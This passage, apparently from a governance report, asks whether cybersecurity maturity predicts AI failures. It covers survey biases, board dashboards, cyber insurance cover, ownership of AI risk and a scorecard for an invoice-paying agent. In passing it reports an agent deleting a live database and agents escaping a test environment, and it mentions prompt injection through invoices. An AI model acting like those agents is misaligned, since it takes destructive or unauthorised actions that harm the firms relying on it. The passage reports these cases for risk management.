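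Large firms tend to have more mature security, but they also run more AI systems and have more employees who can misuse them. If Kroll's mature companies were larger, their size would have hidden some of the benefit of their security. Sector could make that benefit look larger than it is. EY found that only 7% of assets in aerospace, defence and mobility had below-average visibility and protection, and noted that most of the best-covered sectors face stricter security rules. If firms in those sectors are also slower to adopt AI, they will have fewer AI incidents regardless of how good their security is.

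Differences in AI use may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose that, regardless of their security, 40% of firms that use little AI have an incident, and 90% of firms that use a lot do. For AI use alone to produce Kroll's figures, 72% of the most mature firms would have to use little AI, compared with only 2% of the least mature. A difference that large seems unlikely, especially since 69% of the most mature firms had a strategy for a central AI platform.

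### What the surveys count as an incident

Kroll asked about security incidents, which security programmes exist to prevent. An AI agent that pays refunds to the wrong customers would not normally count as one. The 39% reduction would therefore overstate the effect of mature security on AI failures in general, unless mature security prevents the other failures equally well. Suppose it cuts AI security incidents by 39% and has no effect on other AI failures. A firm's total then falls by about 20% if half of its AI failures are security incidents, and by about 4% if only a tenth are.

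Surveys' definitions also differ so much that a firm can't compare itself with all of them. The email security company IRONSCALES commissioned a survey of 501 US managers that used a broad definition, according to Hinton's *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026) reports a figure that combines AI incidents with ordinary security incidents.

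| Survey sponsor | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI applications or models, in two years | 76% |
| Proofpoint | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 42% |
| RSA | A security incident that an AI agent led to | 41% |
| IRONSCALES | An agent acting on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content, in one year | 77%, including 57% with a confirmed case |
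| Kiteworks | Any security or AI-related incident, in one year | 80% |

A firm that suspects an agent once followed a misleading email might answer "yes" to IRONSCALES and "no" to RSA. A vendor could use the higher figure to show that almost every firm has a problem.

All these sponsors sell products or services that security buyers might want after reading the results. A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, the definitions and the headline. Kroll sells help with improving security, so it benefits if the survey finds a large gap between mature and immature firms, while Proofpoint sells AI security tools and benefits from a finding that existing controls fall short. Kroll also sells AI governance services, and writes in *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System* that agentic AI connects risks "in ways that traditional governance frameworks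 cannot contain". Readers can therefore quote Kroll for either the foundation argument or the false-confidence argument.

These biases probably don't account for all 35 points. But some enlarge the gap and others shrink it, and no one can calculate the corrected gap from Kroll's published figures.

### The study that is missing

None of these surveys compares mature and immature firms on AI failures that involve no attack. Cye (2026), a security company's report, claims to be the first to measure cybersecurity maturity and AI risk together. It draws on assessments of firms, which may be more reliable than firms' ratings of themselves. But a measure of where AI could cause harm doesn't show how often it did.

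A better study would compare firms that use AI for the same kind of decision, such as refunds. It could include 100 firms with high security maturity and 100 with low maturity, similar in size, sector and use of AI. At the start, outside assessors would grade every firm's security on one scale, and a separate team would grade its AI governance. That way, firms would not rate themselves, and later incidents could not influence the grades.

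Over the following year, reviewers who didn't know the grades would check 500 randomly chosen AI decisions at each firm against that firm's own policy. Because they would check the same number everywhere, a firm could not look better by failing to notice its mistakes. The researchers would separately count attacks and unwanted actions by agents, using activity logs, complaints and records of restored backups. They would report each as a rate per 10,000 decisions or actions, so that firms didn't look worse just because they used AI more.

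Checking 100,000 decisions at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or about a year's work for two people. If firms' error rates typically differed from their group's average by about 2 percentage points, the study could estimate the difference between the two groups to within about 0.6 points, which is precise enough to distinguish an average error rate of 4% from one of 3%. Persuading 200 firms to let outsiders read their records would be much harder than paying for the reviews, though a regulator or a large insurer might manage it.

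The results would show how an assessor should use a maturity score.

| Result for the more mature firms | How to use the score |
|---|---|
| Fewer security incidents and fewer wrong decisions, even when AI governance is equally good | As a predictor of AI failures in general |
| Fewer of both, but no difference in wrong decisions when AI governance is equally good | As a sign of a well-run firm, though checking its AI governance directly would be better |
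| Fewer security incidents but just as many wrong decisions | As a predictor of security incidents only |
| No difference in either | Not as a predictor of AI failures |

Even the first result wouldn't prove that improving security reduces AI failures, because good managers might be responsible for both the stronger security and the lower number of failures. A corporate group with 40 subsidiaries could test this more directly the next time it upgrades their security. It could randomly choose 20 to upgrade first, leave AI systems and AI policies unchanged at all 40, and compare wrong decisions, unwanted agent actions and security incidents at the two sets of subsidiaries before upgrading the rest.

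## Signs that a firm has mistaken security for AI readiness

Nobody knows how well a cybersecurity maturity score predicts AI failures in general, but a board may treat a high score as proof that the firm is ready for AI. An assessor can check for this mistake in the firm's board reports, minutes and insurance policies.

### How AI becomes a line under cyber

Suppose the retailer's directors receive one page on technology risk each quarter. Most of it is about cybersecurity, such as how many servers lack critical updates and how long the last intrusion took to contain. When the directors start asking about AI, the CISO adds an AI line and rates it green, based on figures the security team already collects. All 12 AI systems have approved accounts, their suppliers have passed a review, staff have finished their training, and no AI system has leaked data.

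Then the refund agent starts getting 4% of its decisions wrong. None of the four figures changes, so the line stays green for three weeks. The directors see green beside "AI" and assume the firm's AI is working properly. To discover the problem, they would have to notice that something is missing from the page, which is much harder than noticing a red mark. The CISO's report is accurate, but nobody asked customer service, which has the complaints, to add a line of its own.

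Parts of this story seem common. Niemann of EY reviewed the 2025 disclosures of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. The audit committee oversaw cybersecurity at 78% of them. About 40% had made at least one committee responsible for AI, usually the audit committee. At 86% of the companies, a director had cybersecurity expertise or the board wanted it, but only 44% mentioned AI in their directors' qualifications. A board with a cyber expert and no AI expert will probably let the cyber expert lead on both. Niemann also found that companies tended to describe their AI oversight more fully when a committee other than audit was in charge.

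Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) says that 95% of CISOs update their boards regularly, but that many of these updates focus more on compliance than strategy.

Directors also tend to see AI's risks as security risks. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 561 directors of US public companies each chose up to three AI risks that most concerned them. The most common choice was cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property (69%), followed by investment without clear returns (44%) and overreliance on AI that weakens human judgement (35%). The first option combined three risks, which must have raised its percentage.

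Companies' annual filings give a different impression. In S&P 500 filings up to August 2025, 38% of companies named AI as a risk to their reputation and only 20% as a cybersecurity risk, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*. Forty-two companies warned about consumer-facing AI, including errors and inappropriate responses, so somebody at those companies knows that AI can fail without an attacker. But the filings are meant to warn investors, and the people who draft them may have no say in what goes on the board's dashboard.

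### How confident directors are, and whether they should be

People who warn of false confidence claim that directors are confident about AI, that this confidence is unjustified, and that mature security causes it. The first claim has the most evidence and the third has the least.

The advisory firm BDO surveyed more than 200 directors of US companies in June 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* that 80% credited their board with "a clear governance framework" for both AI adoption and cybersecurity risk. The question covered both at once, so a director whose board had an excellent process for cybersecurity and a vague one for AI might well have said yes. This is the same fault as in the retailer's dashboard, and it makes the 80% weak evidence of confidence about AI itself.

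Directors are less sure of their own abilities. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) also found that directors expected keeping pace with AI and other emerging technology to be their most significant challenge. In PwC's survey, 71% said their boards needed stronger AI skills. NACD (2025), an association of company directors, reports that only a third were strongly confident in their board's overall skills. Many directors therefore seem to trust their arrangements for overseeing AI more than their understanding of it. This could lead them to rely more on a green mark or to ask more questions, but these surveys don't show which.

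A researcher can tell whether confidence is justified only by comparing what people believe with what is true at the same firm. In *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn*, Sugue (2026) reports that about 200 general counsel and other senior legal executives rated their boards' readiness to oversee AI risk at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Of their organisations, 41% did not have a basic AI governance framework, including 14% with no formal approach. If 80% of these organisations' boards believed they had a clear framework, at least 21% of the boards would be mistaken. This calculation is not valid if the 80% comes from a survey of different firms.

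But the two surveys covered different companies, and a board can have a clear procedure for overseeing AI while its managers are still writing the policy. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that only 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme and that 75% had an AI failure in the past year. The same caution applies to these figures.

ISACA's poll is better evidence because the same people answered both questions. At least a fifth of them believed their organisation could halt an AI system within an hour, although it had no documented, tested process for this. Some may be right, since a good engineer can stop a system without a documented process. The poll still suggests that unjustified confidence exists, but it doesn't show how common it is among directors.

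### Worried security staff

Surveys mostly find that security teams are worried about AI, even though they are the obvious place to look for complacency caused by mature security. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 92% of security leaders were worried about how the growing use of AI agents by staff would affect security. Only 37% said their organisation had a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than the year before. Darktrace sells security software, and its summary gives no sample size.

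Their worries were mainly about security, though. The most common were exposure of sensitive data (61%), violations of data security and other policies (56%), and misuse of AI tools (51%). A CISO can worry about AI agents and still have no plan for one that issues incorrect refunds.

The other survey often used to show worry, Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), needs a closer look. It was sponsored by the security company Netskope and has the headline "Spending is up, but confidence is down". The survey asked 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals how their confidence in defending AI systems against attacks and data leakage had changed over 12 months.

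| Change in confidence | Share |
|---|---|
| Significantly more confident | 8% |
| Somewhat more confident | 31% |
| About the same | 27% |
| Somewhat less confident | 23% |
| Significantly less confident | 6% |
| Did not think about AI security a year ago | 5% |

The headline is wrong, because 39% had gained confidence and only 29% had lost it. The question was also about change in confidence rather than its level, so someone who went from very worried to somewhat worried would count as more confident.

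Some of that new confidence may be misplaced. Only 9% of respondents said their organisation could reliably stop a risky action by an AI agent before it happened. Another 24% could stop some actions, 35% would see the action only in the logs afterwards, and 32% couldn't see what their agents did at all. Since 39% had become more confident and 91% couldn't reliably stop an agent, at least 30% of respondents had become more confident without being able to reliably stop one. The confidence question covered attacks and leaks, so they may still have been right about those. In the past year, 37% had seen an AI tool cause an operational problem, though most of them called it a minor nuisance.

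A firm's board can therefore be calm while its CISO is worried. In that case the problem is the information that reaches the board, and training the security team would do little to fix it.

### Is mature security the cause?

Nobody seems to have tested whether directors of firms with mature security are more likely to overestimate their control of AI. Gartner's *Master AI Risk and Mature Your Governance* states that "false confidence in AI maturity is breeding cybersecurity gaps", but gives no data. It also concerns firms that overrate their AI programmes, whereas the false-confidence argument concerns firms that rate their security correctly but wrongly conclude from it that they are ready for AI.

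The closest evidence against the idea that mature security creates false confidence about AI is Kroll's 2023 study, in which the firms with the weakest security were the most likely to overrate it. People who run a mature programme may have learned how much can go wrong, and may apply that caution to AI. But a firm with weak security has no good score for its directors to mistake for AI readiness.

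A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would give 200 directors the same description of a company and its AI systems, but tell half that the company's security maturity was high and half that it was average. Each director would then choose which subjects to examine further. If 60% of the directors who saw the average score asked about the AI systems' mistakes, compared with 40% of those who saw the high score, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Until someone runs such a test, the causal claim is a plausible guess, and an assessor should check whether each firm has made this mistake rather than assume it has.

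### What triggers a cyber insurance policy

Insurance provides a check from outside the firm. A director who treats AI risk as part of cyber risk will expect the firm's cyber policy to cover AI failures. Insurers can lose money on such claims, so they define what they cover fairly carefully.

A cyber policy pays after an event it names, called a trigger. The liability triggers in the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's cover for lawyers include a data breach, a security breach, late disclosure of either, and failure to keep certain promises in a privacy policy. The *Cyber Insurance Master Policy Wording* (2026) from VMIA, the public insurer of the Australian state of Victoria, covers regulatory penalties when the proceeding is for a data breach or a security breach. The refund agent's mistakes are neither, so a clause like VMIA's would not pay if a consumer regulator fined the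 retailer for them.

Some events that trigger cyber insurance don't require an attacker. A Chubb specimen policy for small businesses treats a failure to handle protected information properly as a cyber incident. Beazley covers income lost through a "system failure" as well as a security breach, and gives the example of a glitch that takes a retailer's tills offline.

PocketOS is a harder case because its own agent used a valid key to delete the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that such a loss has no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger coverage. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) suggests that a policy may pay if an agent causes a conventional incident, such as a data breach, but not if it makes a poor decision within its authority.

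Insurers disagree about which AI losses count as cyber events. QBE told Reuters (carried by Carrier Management, 2026) that it treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and that its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident that AI causes. An executive at Verisk, which supplies insurers with data and standard policy forms, said in the same article that some insurers may class a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a non-cyber event. Coalition's marketing page *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) gives the example of an agent that accidentally deletes a database and says that Coalition built its cover to absorb such failures, but a claim would depend on the policy.

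The table combines these wordings with the guide for buyers in Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*. Any real policy could differ.

| Event | Would a typical cyber policy pay? | Other policy to check |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the customer records | Yes | None needed |
| The refund agent emails a customer's details to a stranger | Usually, as a privacy breach | Technology errors and omissions |
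| A coding agent deletes live data and sales stop for a day | Only if "system failure" is a trigger and includes a permitted deletion | Technology errors and omissions |
| The refund agent pays wrong amounts for three weeks | Probably not | Crime, though many crime policies exclude pure error |
| A chatbot's wrong advice costs a customer money | Probably not | Professional indemnity |
| A hiring tool marks down older applicants | Probably not | Employment practices liability |

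Cyber insurance and security controls are most dependable for the same kinds of failure, and the controls do nothing about the failures in the last three rows. This agreement is only modest evidence for the distinction between security failures and other AI failures, because insurers decide what to cover partly to keep prices predictable and have few past claims involving agents to learn from.

### AI exclusions and AI cover

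The other policies in the table may not pay either, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI from them. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' liability, which pays when someone sues the directors personally. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the text. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI, such as promises made by a chatbot, and for claims over inadequate AI policies, procedures or training. If a firm's insurance has this exclusion, it might not cover a director who is sued for neglecting AI governance.

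In January 2026 three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to US insurers. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that they apply to general liability policies, which cover harms such as injuries, damaged property and defamation. They don't change cyber policies, and each insurer decides whether to use them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing to use them, but nobody yet knew how many had adopted them or how courts would interpret them.

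An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, argues that insurers would not need new exclusions unless existing policies already covered AI liabilities, and that courts interpret exclusions narrowly. Crawford, a lawyer who heads an insurance coverage practice, has a stake in such disputes, but a firm would be unwise to give up on a claim just because its policy doesn't mention AI.

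Insurers have also started to sell cover for the failures that cyber policies miss. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL offer policies for models that perform badly or invent answers. Testudo offers one to firms that use other companies' generative AI, covering third parties' financial losses from the AI's errors. But after the OpenAI escape, Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* noted that insurers had not designed any of the AI policies for an agent that breaks out of its test environment on that scale.

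A retailer may sensibly decide to pay for wrong refunds itself, so a lack of insurance doesn't mean that it manages its AI badly. But its directors should know that they have made that choice. Before anyone opens the policies, an assessor can ask each director to write down whether the cyber policy would pay in three cases, such as a stolen customer file, a deleted database and three weeks of wrong refunds. Chubb advises buyers to ask their broker how all their policies would respond to at least three AI scenarios, and the assessor can compare the directors' answers with the broker's. Unlike the surveys, this checks what directors at a single firm believe against what its insurance actually covers.

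### Six signs, and how to find them

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an assessor should follow each one up before drawing a conclusion.

1. The board's dashboard has one line for AI, and only security figures feed into it. Take the latest board report and ask which number would have changed if an agent had made wrong decisions for three weeks. The answer may be in another report that the directors also read.
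2. When the assessor asks for evidence that the firm's AI works properly, the firm offers a security certificate or a maturity score. Pick one system and ask for its latest test report, then look for the number of mistakes it made on ordinary work. A report that lists only attempted attacks doesn't answer the question.
3. The firm's record of AI incidents contains only attacks and data leaks. Compare it with a month of customer complaints and overturned decisions. A firm that uses AI only to summarise meetings may have little else to record.
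4. Directors discuss AI only in terms of hackers and data. Read a year of board and committee minutes and count the questions about wrong decisions, unfair results and unwanted actions by agents. Minutes can be terse, so ask the committee's chair as well.
5. The CISO has a serious worry about AI that the board has never heard. Ask the CISO in private what the dashboard leaves out, then ask a director what worries the CISO most. If the answers differ, find out who edits the report before it reaches the board.
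6. Directors expect the cyber policy to pay for an AI agent's mistakes. Compare their written predictions with the broker's answer, and check the directors' and officers' policy for an AI exclusion. If nobody at the firm has ever put the question to the broker, the directors have probably been assuming that cyber insurance covers AI.

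## Deciding who owns AI risk and what to add

An assessor who finds some of these signs will probably report them to the CISO, whose team wrote the board report. Whether the CISO should also fix the underlying problems depends on who owns AI risk. The owner is the executive who answers to the board when AI causes harm and who can refuse or stop a use of AI.

### Four possible owners

The case for putting the CISO in charge of AI risk is that the security team already has staff on call, activity logs and control over accounts. It may also have more experience with AI than other departments. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) notes that government security teams have used machine learning to detect intrusions since about 2015, long before most public services used AI for decisions about citizens. But a CISO has no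 special knowledge of refund policy or employment law, and may report on AI using only the security figures the team already collects.

The chief information officer (CIO) runs the firm's systems, so the CIO usually knows what an AI agent connects to and can have engineers add a check or restore an earlier version. However, firms often judge CIOs by how quickly new systems go live, and a CIO who owns AI risk may have to delay their own project.

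A chief AI officer can give AI their full attention and is more likely to understand how a new model could change an agent's behaviour. But many firms create the post to promote AI use, so the officer has the same conflict of interest. A newcomer may also lack the authority to stop a project that the sales director wants.

A committee can bring together people from customer service, finance, law and security before the firm approves a refund agent. It is much less useful if the agent starts paying the wrong customers on a Saturday afternoon, when each member may assume that another is watching the error rate.

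AI may have no owner unless a firm clearly assigns one. Salahuddin and colleagues describe a "governance vacuum" in public bodies, where IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a defined job, but none is responsible for front-line staff's use of AI tools. They derived this from published research and have not yet tested it through interviews or case studies, but a private firm could easily have the same problem.

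### Who owns AI governance now

IANS and Artico Search asked 514 CISOs which executive was primarily accountable for AI governance at their company. Hinton (2026) gives the results in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*.

| Annual revenue | CISOs surveyed | CISO | CIO | Chief AI officer or head of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | Not given |
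| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Not given |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 22% |

CISOs own AI governance much more often at companies with revenue under $1 billion, and the difference is too large to be chance. Smaller companies may have fewer executives to choose from. The figures for the largest companies are less certain. The chief AI officer's lead over the CIO there comes from about three respondents, and the difference between 11% and 7% for CISOs could easily be chance.

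Depending on company size, 15% to 19% of the CISOs said no single executive was accountable. Hinton treats these as companies where nobody holds the job, but some may have given it to a committee or to two executives jointly. The survey doesn't show which arrangement works best, because it didn't compare the companies' AI failures.

Among the largest companies, 65% had a head of AI security, though most of these people also held another leadership job. Hinton defines the role as "a security leader responsible for AI risk", which could lead a board to think it covers wrong refunds and unfair hiring. An assessor should read the job description to check. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

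A sensible arrangement is to make one executive accountable for AI across the firm and give each system an owner in the department that uses it. At the retailer, the head of customer service would own the refund agent and its error rate, while the CISO would own the security controls around it. At a small firm, the accountable executive could be the CISO, as long as departments still answer for their own systems' decisions. A larger firm can give the authority to stop an AI system to someone other than the person who promotes AI.

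An assessor can test the arrangement by asking the CISO and the head of customer service separately who would have the final say if they disagreed about switching off the refund agent. If they name different people, the firm has not settled who owns the risk.

### What bank validators would check

Besides security, a firm could build on model risk management, which banks have long applied to calculations such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank lists its models, tests them before use, and compares their predictions with what later happens. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank has found a problem that would not appear in any security log.

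The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, calls this comparison outcomes analysis. It also recommends "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and get it changed. They need the knowledge to find its faults, the independence to report them and the standing to make colleagues act. The regulators warn that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and that models relying on the same data or assumptions can fail together. Both warnings also apply to copies of an AI agent.

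But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a conventional model that scores loan applications. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that the old guidance fit language models poorly, but that regulators had removed it without replacing it. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test and monitor these models. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that by July examiners were asking about AI governance, suppliers and off switches in routine examinations.

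Regulators have since filled part of the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Cybersecurity is only one of its 16 components, which also include testing, privacy and performance monitoring. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what an agent's failure could cause rather than how advanced its technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

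Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework does not bind banks. The law firm adds that the OCC thinks some model risk principles may be useful for AI agents, and that banks may adapt them to systems that give varying answers or that suppliers continually update.

Model risk management misses some risks too. The April guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a validator might overlook harm to a rejected job applicant if the bank loses no money. Comparing past predictions with outcomes also won't reveal that a customer could use a hidden instruction to take over an agent.

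### What privacy officers and safety engineers would check

A security team can perfectly protect a file that the firm should never have collected. Privacy officers ask whether the firm may use the data, how long it may keep the data and what it has told the people concerned. Suppose the retailer collects customers' addresses for deliveries, and the refund agent begins using their postcodes to guess who is dishonest. A privacy officer should object even if nobody outside the firm sees an address. The same officer would have little reason to examine a purchasing agent that orders 10,000 chairs instead of 1,000, because the order contains no personal data.

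Safety engineers start with the harm and work back to whatever could cause it, including parts that work as designed. They prefer protections that don't depend on good judgement. A microwave oven, for example, stops heating when someone opens the door. The equivalent for the refund agent is ordinary software that rejects any refund larger than the original purchase.

Safety engineers often estimate how frequently parts will fail by chance, but an attacker deliberately searches for the one message that works. The engineers are also used to equipment that stays the same between inspections, whereas a supplier can replace an AI model overnight.

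The table shows what each group might ask about the refund agent.

| Group | Main question | A failure it should find | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | Who could take control of the agent? | A customer's message talks it into a refund | It misreads the rule on sale items |
| Model validators | How often is it wrong? | It misreads the rule on sale items | A hidden instruction that nobody has used yet |
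| Privacy officers | May it use these data? | It judges customers by their postcodes | It pays the same refund twice |
| Safety engineers | What is the worst it could do, and what prevents that? | It pays more than the customer spent | An attacker splits a large theft into small refunds |

This weakens the foundation argument slightly. A firm needs secure accounts whichever discipline it starts from, but it need not build everything else on security. A bank with excellent validators could reasonably start with them, and a maker of medical devices with its safety engineers. The retailer probably has neither, but it can still borrow their methods by having someone outside the project check 500 refunds and by adding the limit on refund size.

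### Extending the security programme to AI

A firm that starts from security can use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), which the industry body released in May. The Alliance assumes that the firm already has a security programme based on something like the NIST framework or ISO 27001. (NIST's Cyber AI Profile makes a similar assumption but is still a draft.)

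The AISMM divides AI security into 12 categories, including governance, identity, monitoring, model security and incident response, each with five levels. A firm at Level 1 has no AI-specific measures, so the Alliance sets objectives only from Level 2 up, with one to three per category at each level. A companion document lists the evidence an assessor should examine. A firm that only buys AI services can leave out the objectives for firms that run their own models.

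The retailer might discover from even a quick review that it doesn't record the agent's prompts, lets the supplier change the model without approval and has no plan for a prompt injection. The Alliance suggests about half an hour for a first self-assessment. It advises most firms against aiming for Level 5 in most categories, because the last improvements are expensive and may reduce risk very little.

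The Alliance describes the AISMM's levels as qualitative rather than a precise score, and Mogull (2026) wrote at the launch, in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, that the objectives had not yet been through public review. More importantly, the AISMM assesses a firm's security programme, and the Alliance says it doesn't show whether a particular AI project is secure. A firm could reach Level 4 in most categories and still have an agent that can pay any amount to anyone.

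Most of the objectives also concern security. The governance category does include ethics and safety reviews for high-risk uses, but the retailer couldn't learn from a good AISMM result how many refunds its agent gets wrong. A board that replaces its cybersecurity score with an AISMM score could therefore repeat the same mistake, with more reason to think it has dealt with AI.

### Running ISO/IEC 42001 beside ISO 27001

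ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation and covers more than security. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, explains that it shares ISO 27001's clause structure and its cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving. A firm with an ISO 27001 certificate already knows how to define what its management system covers, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct the problems they find. It can run both systems with one audit calendar and one set of procedures for keeping documents.

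The newer standard adds 38 controls for AI and a list of risk sources such as model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. Its most useful addition is an assessment of how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. For a hiring tool, an ISO 27001 risk assessment might cover who could read or alter the applications, while the impact assessment should also cover what happens to a well-qualified 58-year-old whom the tool ranks too low to get an interview.

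An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still describes a process rather than the quality of a system's decisions. Salahuddin and colleagues compared the text of five governance frameworks, including both ISO standards, with the failures they expect in public bodies. They concluded that none gave enough practical detail on unapproved AI tools or on incidents for which no department is accountable.

A software company whose customers ask for the certificate may have good reason to get it. A retailer with a single refund agent would probably gain more from an impact assessment and daily checks of the agent's decisions than from paying for certification.

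### Separate duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also makes security only one of several requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a risk-management system, Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and separate provisions cover data governance and human oversight. A hiring tool could therefore resist every attack and still break the law because its provider never dealt with the risk of discrimination. Most of these duties fall on the provider, so a firm that buys the tool has fewer than one that develops and sells it.

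The July amendment delayed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Certification may not be enough when those dates arrive. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of legal compliance. Following a standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU has adopted it for that purpose, and the EU has not done so for ISO/IEC 42001.

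### A scorecard for one agent

Suppose a furniture wholesaler has an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and drafts payments for a clerk to release. The finance director wants the assistant to release the payments itself. An assessor scores eight areas from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the firm has nothing dependable, and a 3 means it has a working control that it has tested on this assistant.

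| Area | Score | What the assessor found |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 4 | The firm encrypts the ledger and tests its backups every quarter |
| Access management | 4 | The assistant has its own account, and its keys expire after 15 minutes |
| Suppliers | 4 | The assistant's maker gives 30 days' notice before changing the AI model |
| Incident response | 4 | Engineers are on call at night and rehearse twice a year |
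| Resistance to prompt injection | 2 | A filter screens invoices, but the assistant can read the whole ledger while it reads them |
| Limits on agent actions | 1 | With permission to pay, it could send any amount to any bank account |
| Testing of outputs | 2 | A clerk checked 30 drafts before launch, and nobody has repeated the test |
| Stopping and reversing actions | 1 | Nobody has practised stopping it, and payments leave at once |

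The four security areas average 4.0, all eight areas average 2.75, and the lowest score is 1. A director who sees only the 4.0 would probably approve the plan. A director who sees only the 2.75 would be more cautious but might think the firm needs moderate improvement, even though nothing would prevent the assistant from emptying the bank account.

The wholesaler should use its lowest score to decide whether the assistant may move money, because high scores in other areas can't make up for the missing payment limit. If the wholesaler raised all four security scores to 5, its full average would rise to 3.25, but the assistant could still pay any amount to anyone.

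This rule works only if the assessor includes the areas that matter for the action being assessed. A low score for reversing payments matters much less while the assistant only drafts them, because the clerk can delete a bad draft. The firm should also choose the areas and the pass mark before scoring begins. Otherwise someone could merge "limits on agent actions" with "access management", give the combined row a 3, and hide one of the 1s.

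The wholesaler sets a pass mark of 3 in every area, so for now the clerk must continue to release payments.

### What the wholesaler should fix first

The wholesaler pays about 60 invoices a day, averaging £500 each, from an account that holds £1.5 million. A misplaced decimal point or a hidden instruction could therefore cost far more than the £30,000 it normally pays out in a day.

The first repair is to limit the assistant's payments through ordinary software. The firm allows no more than £2,000 per invoice and £40,000 a day, and only to bank accounts that an employee has verified. These limits cut the most it can lose in a day from £1.5 million to £40,000, and a mistaken payment would go to a known supplier, who may well return it. An off switch would be a worse first step, because a single unlimited payment could go out before anyone used the switch.

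Next, the firm holds each day's payments until 4 p.m., so staff have time to cancel them, and practises stopping the assistant. Suppose these two repairs raise the scores for limits to 4 and for stopping and reversing to 3. The full average rises to about 3.4, and a board that used the average with the same pass mark would now let the assistant make payments. But the lowest score is still 2, because the assistant's resistance to prompt injection and the testing of its outputs haven't improved.

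The firm should deal with prompt injection before testing the assistant, because the fix changes the design and earlier test results might not apply. After the change, the AI model that reads an invoice can return only the invoice number and amount. Ordinary software then looks up the order and prepares the payment. A dishonest supplier could still get the model to return a false amount, but the software would reject any amount that didn't match the order.

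Someone outside the finance department then runs the new version on 300 past invoices for which the firm knows the correct payment. If it makes no mistakes, its true error rate is probably below 1%. At 60 invoices a day, a 1% error rate would still mean about three wrong payments in a five-day week. If these were average-sized payments that the firm should not have made at all, they would total roughly £1,500. The firm can decide whether the clerk's time is worth more than that.

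The finance director proposed the project, so shouldn't make this decision alone. The CISO can confirm that the payment limits work, the outside tester can report the errors, and the executive accountable for AI can then approve or refuse the change. If the assistant's maker later announces a new AI model, the wholesaler has 30 days to test it on the same 300 invoices. If the new model fails, the clerk can go back to releasing payments.
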